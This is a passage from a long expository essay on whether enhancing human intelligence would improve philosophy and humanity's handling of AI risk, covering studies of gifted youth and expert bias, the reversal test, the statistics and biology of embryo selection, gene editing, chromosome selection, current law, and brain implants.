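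A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, was more hopeful. *Homo sapiens* is only about a quarter of a million years old and may be barely past the minimum intelligence needed for technology. The commenter compared the human mind to a programming language that can just about express any program but makes every program painful to write. On this view, problems are hard mainly because people are near the bottom of the intelligence scale, and even 20 or 30 more IQ points could make a large difference.

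Some philosophical questions may also have no answer. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* reports that some people now respond to the lack of progress by saying that such questions have no true or false answers, or that knowing the answers is not a main goal of philosophy. Intelligence might still help to show that a question has no answer. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, until nineteenth-century work showed that this is impossible. In population ethics, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy a certain set of conditions that each look compelling. If enhanced people showed there was nothing more to discover, humanity would have to settle what to do with the galaxies by choice or bargaining, which it could have done without waiting.

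Assuming this in advance would be risky. Dai considers noncognitivism, the theory that moral statements do not state facts. He takes it to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values, so how they reflected on them would not matter. An AI built on that theory would be disastrous if people can make moral mistakes and need help to avoid them.

### Achievement at the top of the range

Some of the best data on very intelligent people come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed gifted children since the 1970s. Its researchers give children of about 13 the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds, because gifted children tend to score near the top on tests for their own age, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

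*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability, whom the researchers divided into quarters by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, obtained a patent or reached a very high income. The results were similar after the researchers accounted for education and the quality of people's universities. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

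They also report on 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, nearly all with estimated IQs of 160 or more. About three decades later, 44% had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% had patents, compared with 1%. But only 24% had a peer-reviewed publication, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. If a society produced thousands of people at this level, most of them might not become researchers, let alone philosophers.

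These studies measure output. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, a follow-up of 1,650 participants after four decades, counted 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles, 681 patents and $358 million in grants. A philosophy article counts toward such a total whether its thesis is true or false. The results are therefore good evidence that intelligence increases the amount of intellectual work people do, but much weaker evidence that it makes philosophical answers more accurate.

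People's relative strengths matter too. The researchers gave 563 participants tests of spatial ability in addition to the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had published refereed work or obtained a patent, and 27 of these had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences. As teenagers, this group had been stronger in verbal than in spatial ability, while the patent holders had the opposite pattern. Mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together accounted for 18% of the variation in the kind of work people went on to do. Two people with the same IQ can have very different strengths, so a program that raised IQ without regard to those strengths might produce many engineers and few philosophers.

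### Bias among experts and intelligent people

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers have steadier moral judgment than other people. They presented moral dilemmas in varying orders to more than 300 philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing a man into its path. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles they said they accepted afterward.

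In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not help. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were as susceptible as the rest.

The order in which two stories are presented has no bearing on whether an act is wrong, so at least some of these judgments were unreliable. But the studies compared philosophers with people who lacked their training, not more intelligent philosophers with less intelligent ones. They support the premise that present experts cannot answer the questions reliably, but they do not show whether greater intelligence would help.

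Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether more intelligent people show less myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favor of one's own side. In two experiments published in 2007, they asked 1,484 university students to rate contentious factual claims related to their sex, smoking, drinking or religion. They measured bias by the gap between groups' ratings, such as the gap between smokers and nonsmokers on a claim about smoking. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that the more intelligent students were less biased.

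In another of their experiments, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Again, students with higher test scores were no fairer. In a 2013 review of this research with Maggie Toplak, Stanovich and West reported that intelligence helps somewhat when an experimenter tells people to set their own opinions aside. More intelligent people seem better able to reason fairly when they try, but they don't seem more inclined to try.

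This weakens the hope that enhanced people would notice when they were rationalizing. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of people a step or two beyond Einstein, and students at one university can't show what such people would be like. But if very good students are hardly fairer than average ones, expecting fairness to improve at higher levels of intelligence requires some further reason.

Other researchers have asked whether reflective people hold different philosophical opinions. They measure reflection with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. For *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022), Nick Byrd gave such tests to 1,299 people in two studies that included philosophers. Those who did well were more likely to be atheists and to accept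 harming one person to save several. Most of the links disappeared when Byrd controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality and philosophical training, but the link with belief in God remained.

If more reflective people tend to hold particular philosophical opinions, that pattern might be a clue to which opinions are correct, since the same people are less likely to fall for the trick in the bat-and-ball problem. The pattern might also come from the schools and subcultures that reflective people tend to share. Opinions about the existence of God can't be checked against an agreed answer, as answers to the bat-and-ball problem can.

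None of these studies included anyone beyond the existing human range of ability. The most able group in the American project was selected for ability found in 1 in 10,000 people, while strong enhancement of an already exceptional person could produce ability found in one person in billions. Any claim about philosophers that able is an extrapolation from data that are mostly about something other than philosophy.

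### Self-skepticism

If intelligence does not make people fair to opposing arguments, something else must explain why some thinkers are fairer than others. In *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli guesses that some extremely bright people are 100 or even 1,000 times better than others at avoiding confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

In an essay about his own thinking, Dai writes that his SAT score corresponds to an IQ of about 135 and that he found cryptography full of people much smarter than himself. Yet he published his design for digital money in 1998 and was arguing for an AI pause by 2004, both years before the ideas became popular. He considers luck as an explanation but leans toward a combination of fairly high intelligence, unusual self-skepticism and independence from employers.

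He thinks cryptography taught him the self-skepticism. Flaws in a cryptographic design can be extremely hard to find, but nobody can deny them once someone points them out, so overconfident designers are soon embarrassed. He also made enough money to stop working for others in his late twenties, which let him think and say what he liked. He suggests that overconfidence and institutional pressure may sometimes delay important conclusions by years or decades, even among people with much higher IQs, and that genetic enhancement may not be enough unless people also reduce these distortions.

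This is one man's explanation of his own successes, which he selected himself. But it fits Stanovich's results and suggests an easier experiment. If self-skepticism comes from years of having one's errors exposed, people could try to train philosophers that way now. This would be difficult because philosophy has no equivalent of breaking a code to expose an error.

### Intelligence and strategic judgment

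A comment under Benson-Tilsen's essay makes a broader case against relying on intelligence. The commenter took an IQ of 145 as a cutoff, which about 11 million people would exceed, and said that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who wasn't. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but the commenter now concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little for humanity's poor strategic judgment, and could make things worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

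The commenter was very probably Wei Dai. Benson-Tilsen replied by asking how accurate the SAT is, how selective the commenter's cryptography research environment had been, and whether the commenter wasn't the smartest person in a room of 1,000 random people. In his November essay, Dai discusses his SAT score and his gifted colleagues in cryptography, and guesses that his intelligence is nearer the 99.9th percentile, an IQ of about 146.

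Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the figure of 11 million was too high, because it assumed a worldwide average of 100, when test designers had set that average in rich, healthy countries. The commenter, who had got the number from an AI model, asked it to recalculate. It gave 1 million with a world average of 90, and 7.5 million with regional data, of whom 6.1 million were in East Asia. Two other models gave 4.5 or 5.5 million for East Asia. All of these estimates are unreliable, partly because, as Benson-Tilsen had warned, Chinese scores might come mainly from Beijing and Shanghai. But the argument works about as well with 1 million people as with 11 million.

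A more serious weakness is that the argument doesn't compare highly intelligent people with everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people in the world work on the danger from AI, and that half of them have IQs above 145. Using the 7.5 million estimate, about 1 in 7,500 highly intelligent people would be doing this work, compared with about 1 in 8 million of the rest. Highly intelligent people would be roughly a thousand times more likely to do it, even though almost none of them did. The commenter's observation is therefore compatible with a strong link between intelligence and strategic judgment. Some of the highly intelligent people who don't do this work may also have considered the danger and disagreed about its size, or preferred to work on mathematics.

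The observation does show that high intelligence is nowhere near enough, as Benson-Tilsen accepted. He replied that strategic competence, like other rare abilities such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people very well, organizing large groups, and wisdom, needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence helps people who have those traits a lot. People without them can partly compensate with intelligence, but inefficiently, and only if they have also picked up the right ideas. For example, someone with no gift for empathy can learn to understand others fairly well by being very smart and working very hard at it.

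On this account, enhancement would help partly by increasing the number of people who have both high intelligence and the other traits. If one person in 10,000 has the other traits, regardless of IQ, then a million additional people with IQs above 145 would include about 100 who had both. That could be a large gain for a field as small as philosophy, though it would require a lot of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen concluded that enhancement is still very valuable, but that it is also important to learn how to influence the other traits and to give enhanced children a good intellectual environment.

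### The reversal test

Some arguments for enhancement don't depend on studies. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect bias in favor of the status quo. Under the test, someone who thinks that raising people's intelligence would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, needs to explain why the present level happens to be about right.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the danger from AI. Making people less intelligent would not make humanity safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably help. One can argue the same about philosophy, since hardly anyone thinks that philosophers would make more progress if they all lost 15 IQ points.

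*HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that society has adapted to people as they are now, so any fast change in intelligence, in either direction, could do damage. Institutions that can usually tell when an ordinary scientist is mistaken or lying might not be able to tell with someone far more intelligent. That would be a reason for the present level of intelligence to be the best one, at least in the short run.

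In Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, a poison in the water supply is going to lower everyone's intelligence permanently, so people use gene therapy to raise it by the same amount. Years later the poison unexpectedly disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Few people would want to damage their brains to return to the old level. The example is a good answer to anyone who just prefers things as they are. It is a weaker answer to worries about adaptation, because everyone in it changes together, while real enhancement would probably begin with a small group.

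The reversal test makes it likely that somewhat more intelligent philosophers would do somewhat better, but its main limitation for deferral is that it doesn't show how much better. It can't show that 50 more IQ points would be enough to settle population ethics, and if McGinn is right about consciousness, progress on that question could stop well before a gain of that size.

### More capable but not wiser

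Benson-Tilsen's second essay collects reasons why enhancement might increase the danger from AI, not all of which he believes. One is that enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Humanity is already at risk from people who pursue technology skillfully but unwisely, so making people more skillful may be dangerous.

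In a related argument, Benson-Tilsen suggests that this could happen even if intelligence helped with everything, because it would speed up AI development more than alignment. Developers can run experiments, see at once what works, and combine one new technique with many others. In alignment, researchers often lack the concepts to ask the right question, and new ideas tend to rule out approaches rather than suggest new ones. A researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before doing anything useful, so many people can't easily work in parallel. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas.

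He thinks that a larger number of extremely intelligent people would do the most for alignment, while AI development would also gain from a larger number of moderately intelligent people. He describes alignment problems as more philosophical than technical, so much of this would apply to philosophy too. A modest increase in intelligence across the population could therefore widen the gap between what people can build and what they understand, which could make a small enhancement worse than either a large one or none.

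In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen answers the wisdom objection by arguing that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding. He sees no clear limit to how much people could improve at any of this. That is plausible, but Stanovich's research suggests that people with higher test scores aren't much fairer to opposing arguments, and such fairness is surely part of wisdom. A task can demand a lot of thought and still depend mainly on something that IQ tests don't measure.

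This becomes a practical problem when someone has to choose what to enhance. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. One commenter called the wisdom objection the strongest argument against enhancement and wished for a "WQ" test alongside the IQ test, but thought that collecting enough data to use one would take far too long. Benson-Tilsen is interested in developing such a measure, and thinks that better ideas plus some extra intelligence could make people wiser in the meantime. Until a measure exists, anyone trying to produce better philosophers will mostly select for IQ and leave the rest to upbringing and education.

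## Embryo selection and gene editing

Choosing an embryo for its IQ requires a way to predict IQ from DNA. Some diseases are easy to predict from DNA. A specific mutation in the HBB gene causes sickle cell anemia, for example, and a laboratory can look for it, as Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. Intelligence has no comparable gene. Thousands of common variants each raise or lower IQ by a small fraction of a point, so a useful prediction has to combine the effects of many variants.

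### From genome studies to ranked embryos

Researchers look for these variants in genome-wide association studies. They recruit several hundred thousand people who have taken a cognitive test and given a DNA sample, then read each person's DNA at places where people commonly differ by one letter. A person inherits one copy of each place from each parent, and so carries a given letter zero, one or two times. For each place, they estimate how much the average test score changes with each extra copy of the letter, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.

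Neighboring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant may correlate with IQ only because it lies close to another one that affects the brain. Statistical methods divide the estimated effect among neighbors and shrink estimates that are probably noise, but they often can't identify the causal variant. Prediction works well enough without this knowledge, but editing requires changing the causal variant itself.

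A polygenic score is the sum of these small effects. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3 IQ points per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third gets 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. A real score includes thousands of variants or more. Its developers then test it on people who were not in the original study and calculate R², the share of the differences in IQ that the score predicts.

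To rank embryos, a fertility clinic takes a few cells from each one several days after fertilization. A laboratory copies and reads the DNA and calculates a score for each embryo. The clinic transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb first and freezes the others.

### The expected gain

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a polygenic score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ through direct genetic effects (the effects of a person's own DNA), the predicted part of IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points across the population.

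Embryos from one couple vary less than that. Each parent passes on a random mix of their two copies of each chromosome, and this shuffling produces half of the genetic variance in the population. The other half is differences between families, which a couple can't select from. The standard deviation of the prediction among a couple's embryos is therefore 15 × √(R²/2).

The last input is the number of embryos, n. Let i(n) be how many standard deviations above the mean the largest of n random draws from a bell curve lies on average. The expected gain over an average embryo is

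gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × i(n)

For ten embryos, i(n) is about 1.54. With an R² of 0.09, the standard deviation among the embryos is 15 × √0.045, or 3.2 IQ points, and the expected gain is 4.9 points. The table shows the gain for other values.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.09 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
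| 100 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Doubling the gain requires either a score with four times the R² or, for a couple starting with ten embryos, roughly a hundred times as many embryos. The last column assumes a score that captures every additive genetic effect, in a population where those effects explain half of the variance in IQ. Even then, selecting the best of 1,000 embryos would gain 24 points. Strong enhancement requires 30 to 50 points, so a single round of selection would almost certainly fall short.

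### Why real gains are smaller

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical yield of an IVF cycle at three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40.

The best embryo may also fail to become a baby. Suppose a 40-year-old has ten embryos, of which four have normal chromosomes. With an R² of 0.09, the best of the four has an expected advantage of 3.3 points. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, she will often have her second or third choice, and the expected gain falls to about 1.7 points. The essayist Gwern Branwen modeled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. The best score available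 in 2016 would have added about 3 points under ideal selection from ten embryos. He estimated realistic gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points for the two groups.

Selecting for IQ may mean passing over the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope, which clinics would normally transfer first. Parents will probably also care about other traits. Karavani and colleagues showed that selecting for several unrelated traits, weighted equally, divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. A couple who selected equally for IQ and three unrelated traits would get half the IQ gain of selecting for IQ alone.

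A score can also predict IQ for reasons unrelated to the child's own DNA. Parents who carry variants associated with high scores may read more to their children. The children then do better partly because of the reading, which inflates the variants' apparent effect in a genome study. All of a couple's embryos would grow up with the same parents, so this part of the score's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. Variants that happen to be common in well-off groups cause the same problem.

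Researchers can correct for this by testing the score on siblings, who share parents and a background but have different DNA. They check how well the difference between siblings' scores predicts the difference between their IQs. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this test matters especially for embryo companies, because they sell comparisons between genomes from the same family. Scores usually do worse on this test. For instance, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found that they worked less well among relatives than in the general population.

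The expected gain is also only an average. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average IQ choosing from ten embryos using a genetic score that predicts 15% of the variance in IQ. They assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together captured all the heritable differences. The child's expected IQ would be about 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and about one such child in four would be below 100. They also looked at height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in 7 families and shorter than the family's average in 5. The score for height was far more accurate than any genetic score for IQ at the time.

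### Published estimates and company claims

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of R². Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, asked what selection could do once scientists understood the genetics. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they simulated 10 million couples whose embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points and found that choosing the best of ten gave a gain of 11.5 points. This result corresponds to the last column of the table above, which assumes an almost perfect score that nobody has.

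Karavani and colleagues used a polygenic score available in 2019, derived from a study of 234,569 people. It predicted 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. In their simulations, selecting from ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and selecting from five gained about 2.5.

Scores have improved since then. The developers of one recent commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 among siblings. The sibling figure corresponds to a direct R² of about 0.13 and a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos. However, a test that takes only a few minutes is a noisy measure of intelligence, which makes the score look less accurate than it is. After correcting for this in two groups of siblings, the developers estimated the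 correlation at 0.45, which implies an R² of 0.20 and gains of 7.3 points from ten embryos or 5.5 from five.

These are probably the best numbers available, because the developers evaluated the score on siblings whose data they had not used to train it. But they have not fully disclosed how they built the score, so outsiders can't reproduce its accuracy. The corrected figure also depends on how noisy the test is. The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more skeptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he derives an upper limit of about 6 points from ten embryos for scores based on genome-wide association studies. The commercial score is just under this limit before the correction and above it afterward.

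Companies advertise gains in the same range or make them sound larger. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favor of genetic enhancement, says the company Heliospect offers a service that adds 3 to 7 IQ points. The startup Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the best one is about 7 points above the average, which is the fairer comparison because parents who don't select get a random embryo. A gain of 7 points would require a direct R² of about 0.19.

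A couple choosing among five good embryos might gain about 4 or 5 IQ points for their child today, before accounting for losses in the IVF process. That could matter to the child, but it would only raise an IQ of 145 to about 150, far less than supporters of deferral want.

### Repeated selection and laboratory-made eggs

Selection adds up over generations, as farmers have long known. Iterated embryo selection would compress many generations into a few years by leaving out the people. Shulman first described it in 2009, and his paper with Bostrom gives the steps:

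1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as intended, then implant the final embryos.

If each round of iterated selection adds 5 IQ points, ten rounds might add as much as 50, though the real total would be lower because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the maximum gain at 65 points for five rounds and 130 for ten, assuming a nearly perfect polygenic score and selection of the best of ten embryos each time. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) described iterated selection as possibly the only method besides brain emulation that could raise intelligence enough to change humanity's chances with AI in this century.

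The obstacle is the second step, in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells or stem cells in the laboratory. In 2016, Orie Hikabe and colleagues in Japan made eggs from mouse stem cells, bred healthy pups from them and obtained new stem cells from the resulting embryos. This completed the cycle in mice for eggs. But the developing eggs needed supporting cells from the ovaries of mouse fetuses. To use this method in humans, researchers would have to make the equivalent human cells or get them from aborted fetuses.

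Human work is less advanced. Researchers can turn human stem cells into the early precursors of eggs and sperm, and multiply them, but by the end of 2025 nobody had reported growing a working human egg this way. A team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a shortcut in September 2025. They removed the nuclei from donated eggs, replaced them with nuclei from skin cells, and made the eggs discard half the chromosomes. Of 82 eggs, about 9% developed for six days after fertilization. All had abnormal chromosomes, because the eggs discarded chromosomes at random instead of one from each pair. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it wouldn't provide an unlimited supply.

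The safety risks are serious. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that determine whether the mother's or the father's copy of certain genes is active, and mistakes in these marks cause severe developmental disorders. Cells also pick up mutations as they multiply in a dish. When Japanese researchers made eggs from the cells of male mice in 2023, only 7 of 630 embryos became pups, a success rate that is acceptable for mouse research but too low for treating people.

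Repeating the process adds two more risks. Shulman and Bostrom warned about inbreeding. Preventing it would require many donors or some selection against harmful recessive genes, and using many donors would make the children less closely related to the parents who raised them. The other risk is that the score could become inaccurate without anyone noticing, because every round would break up the combinations of neighboring variants that made it accurate. Cattle breeders measure each generation and update their predictions, but ten rounds in a dish would produce no living person to test until the end.

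Laboratory-made eggs would also help with a single round of selection, because parents could choose from a hundred embryos instead of five. With a genetic predictor whose R² is 0.20, that would raise the gain from 5.5 IQ points to about 12. Branwen expects that somewhere in the hundreds of embryos, testing one more would cost more than the benefit is worth.

### Choosing chromosomes

Embryo selection is inefficient because it chooses among whole genomes. An embryo with an excellent chromosome 1 may have a poor chromosome 2, and across the genome these advantages and disadvantages mostly cancel out. Choosing each chromosome separately would avoid this.

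If the 22 pairs of non-sex chromosomes matter equally and the score has a standard deviation of S in the population, each single chromosome has a standard deviation of S/√44. The better of a parent's two copies is on average 0.56 of these standard deviations above the mean of the two. Taking the better copy of all 22 chromosomes from each of two parents therefore gives an expected gain of 44 × 0.56 × S/√44, or about 3.7 S. With an R² of 0.09, S is 4.5 points and the gain is nearly 17 points, compared with 4.9 from choosing the best of ten embryos. With an R² of 0.20, the gain is 25 points. Choosing among chromosomes from several donors could add more, so chromosome selection is one of the few methods that might reach strong enhancement without repeated cycles.

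But no one can do it in humans. Reading a sperm's DNA destroys the sperm, so a laboratory can't pick the best one. The alternative is to move whole chromosomes between cells. In 2015, Marianna Paulis and colleagues replaced a defective X chromosome in mouse stem cells with a healthy one. Doing this for 22 pairs would be far harder, and each transfer could break a chromosome or leave the cell with an extra one. The chromosomes would also need the right chemical marks, as they do in laboratory-made eggs.

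### Editing at many sites

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo or reproductive cell, and the change passes to descendants. It could introduce useful variants that neither parent has. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) calculated that if doctors could edit multiple variants at once, changing a fairly small number could greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and major depression.

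This result depends on a model geneticists often use, in which underlying risk follows a bell curve and people get the disease if their risk passes a threshold. If 5% of people are beyond the threshold, edits that lower someone's underlying risk by one standard deviation reduce their chance of getting the disease from 5% to about 0.4%. IQ has no such threshold, so a shift of one standard deviation is just 15 points.

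Three scientists, including Shai Carmi, a senior author on the 2019 embryo study, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) accepts that large reductions in risk are possible in theory but argues that the technology has considerable risks and uncertain benefits. One reason for doubt is that genome studies often identify a variant located near the one that affects the trait, and editing the wrong variant would do nothing. Many variants also affect several traits. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric disorders but raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Effects on personality are possible too.

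Both problems are worse for intelligence because raising it would take more edits. If each correct edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits, or 450 if only one in three of the chosen variants were causal. With that many edits, each one would have to be extremely safe. If every edit had a 1% chance of doing serious damage, an embryo with 150 edits would have only a 22% chance of escaping serious damage. If the risk were one in 10,000 per edit, that chance would be over 98%.

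The most impressive example of mass editing is a group of pigs that the company eGenesis and its collaborators bred as kidney donors and described in 2023. The pigs had 69 edits, but 59 of these disabled copies of nearly the same viral sequence, so the editing tool could find all the copies with the same instructions. Variants that affect intelligence are all different, so each needs its own instructions.

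Results in human embryos have been less encouraging. In 2020, Michael Zuccaro and colleagues at Columbia University used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, on a single gene in human embryos. Cells often failed to repair the cut and lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools can change one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which makes such losses less likely, but they can still edit the wrong place. The embryo may also divide before the editing is finished, leaving different cells with different DNA. A test of a few cells can then miss an error in the rest.

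Editing stem cells would avoid much of this. A laboratory could edit them in stages, read their entire genomes, discard those with errors and make an embryo from a good one. But this would require either in vitro gametogenesis or cloning. Companies are working on something simpler in the near term. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is testing its technology for repairing genes that cause disease. Success would show that an embryo can survive a few edits, but justifying hundreds would take much more evidence.

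### Whether additive predictions hold

All of these calculations add up small effects that researchers estimated in people of ordinary ability. The method clearly fails if taken far enough. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects, and each has a good and a bad version that are equally common. Someone with every good version would be 141 standard deviations above the genetic average. If the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of about 10 points, that person would have an IQ of about 1,500. Such a score is meaningless, so the effects must stop adding up somewhere between 100 and 1,500.

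Animal and plant breeding suggests that this point may be a long way off. Researchers at the University of Illinois have selected corn for oil content since 1896 and raised it from about 5% to over 20%, far more than in any plant in the original population. Broiler chickens now grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s. Selection on many genetic variants with small effects can take a trait well outside its original range.

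Selective breeding also gives reason for caution. Karavani and colleagues cite serious health problems in chickens and dairy cattle bred for growth or production. Enhanced people would also have to stay sane and be able to do research, requirements that don't arise in breeding corn. A brain is a compromise between many demands, such as energy use and head size at birth, and a variant that helps an average person might do nothing, or cause harm, in someone who already has thousands of others like it.

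How much this matters depends on where enhancement starts. If the expected IQ of an average couple's child were raised to 145, the child would have an unusual combination of variants but an overall score well within the known range. Going from 145 to 195 would mean relying on the estimates in a range that hardly anyone has ever reached, and Benson-Tilsen's goal of 205 is higher still. The additive prediction is therefore fairly credible for producing many more people as able as today's best scientists, but much less credible for producing people more able than any of them.

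### Editing adult brains

Editing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but delivering the gene editor to the cells is much harder. An embryo begins as one cell, whereas an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the editor would have to reach a large share of them.

The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep out most molecules in the blood. Viruses can carry editing tools past this barrier or into the fluid around the brain, but the usual ones hold so little DNA that researchers have to split a typical editor between two of them. The immune system may also attack the virus, especially if a patient needs repeated doses. In 2025, a team led by the Broad Institute and the Jackson Laboratory used viruses to correct a single mutation in the brains of newborn mice with a severe neurological disease, and the mice lived longer.

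Even perfectly delivered gene edits might achieve little in an adult, because many of the relevant genes probably affect how the brain forms before birth and in childhood. Changing them in a 40-year-old would not rebuild the brain. Nobody knows what fraction of the variants would still have an effect. Changing hundreds of genes in a working brain could also cause seizures or cancer, and there would be no way to reverse the edits.

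### The law in 2026

The United States has the most permissive rules on embryo screening. Federal law doesn't limit which traits a clinic may test for. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, from December 2026, reports that the start-up Nucleus offers predictions of height, eye color and intelligence. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, reports that professional societies consider the technology unready for clinics, where it is not standard care.

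Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for specific single-gene conditions and chromosome abnormalities, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*. Some British patients have got around the rule by asking their clinics for the embryos' genetic data and sending it to American companies. Much of the rest of Europe permits testing only when there is a high risk of a serious medical condition. China and Israel do not permit selection for traits, according to Karavani and colleagues' 2019 survey of the law. Ishii's *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (February 2026) recommends that governments consider prohibiting polygenic selection, though they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that begin late in life.

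Heritable editing faces much stricter laws. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, a critical response to Visscher and colleagues, points out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit it. The treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which about 30 countries have ratified. Britain has not, but its law forbids starting a pregnancy with an embryo that has altered nuclear DNA. The law also requires the eggs and sperm used in treatment to come from ovaries and testes, which rules out laboratory-made ones.

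China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The law followed He Jiankui's announcement in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, for which he went to prison for three years. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Clinics can't legally proceed without the agency's permission, even though no statute bans heritable editing outright.

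## Brain implants and brain emulation

Brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation could in principle enhance people who are already alive, whereas embryo selection can only help people not yet born and gene editing may do little for adults. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer, reading its activity or stimulating it. Brain emulation, also called uploading, would run a detailed software copy of a particular brain.

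### What implants can do in 2026

A brain implant might restore a lost ability, let someone communicate with a computer faster, or improve thinking itself. Nearly all the progress so far has been in restoring lost abilities.

The best-known implants read from the motor cortex, a strip of the brain that controls movement. When a paralyzed person tries to move a finger, neurons there still fire, but the signal never reaches the hand. Electrodes detect the firing, and software learns which patterns match which attempted movements. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that lets paralyzed people type by attempting to move their fingers on an ordinary keyboard. The software needs as few as 30 practice sentences, and a simple language model corrects its output. The faster of two participants reached 110 characters, or 22 words,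 a minute. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, 1.6% of the words were wrong.

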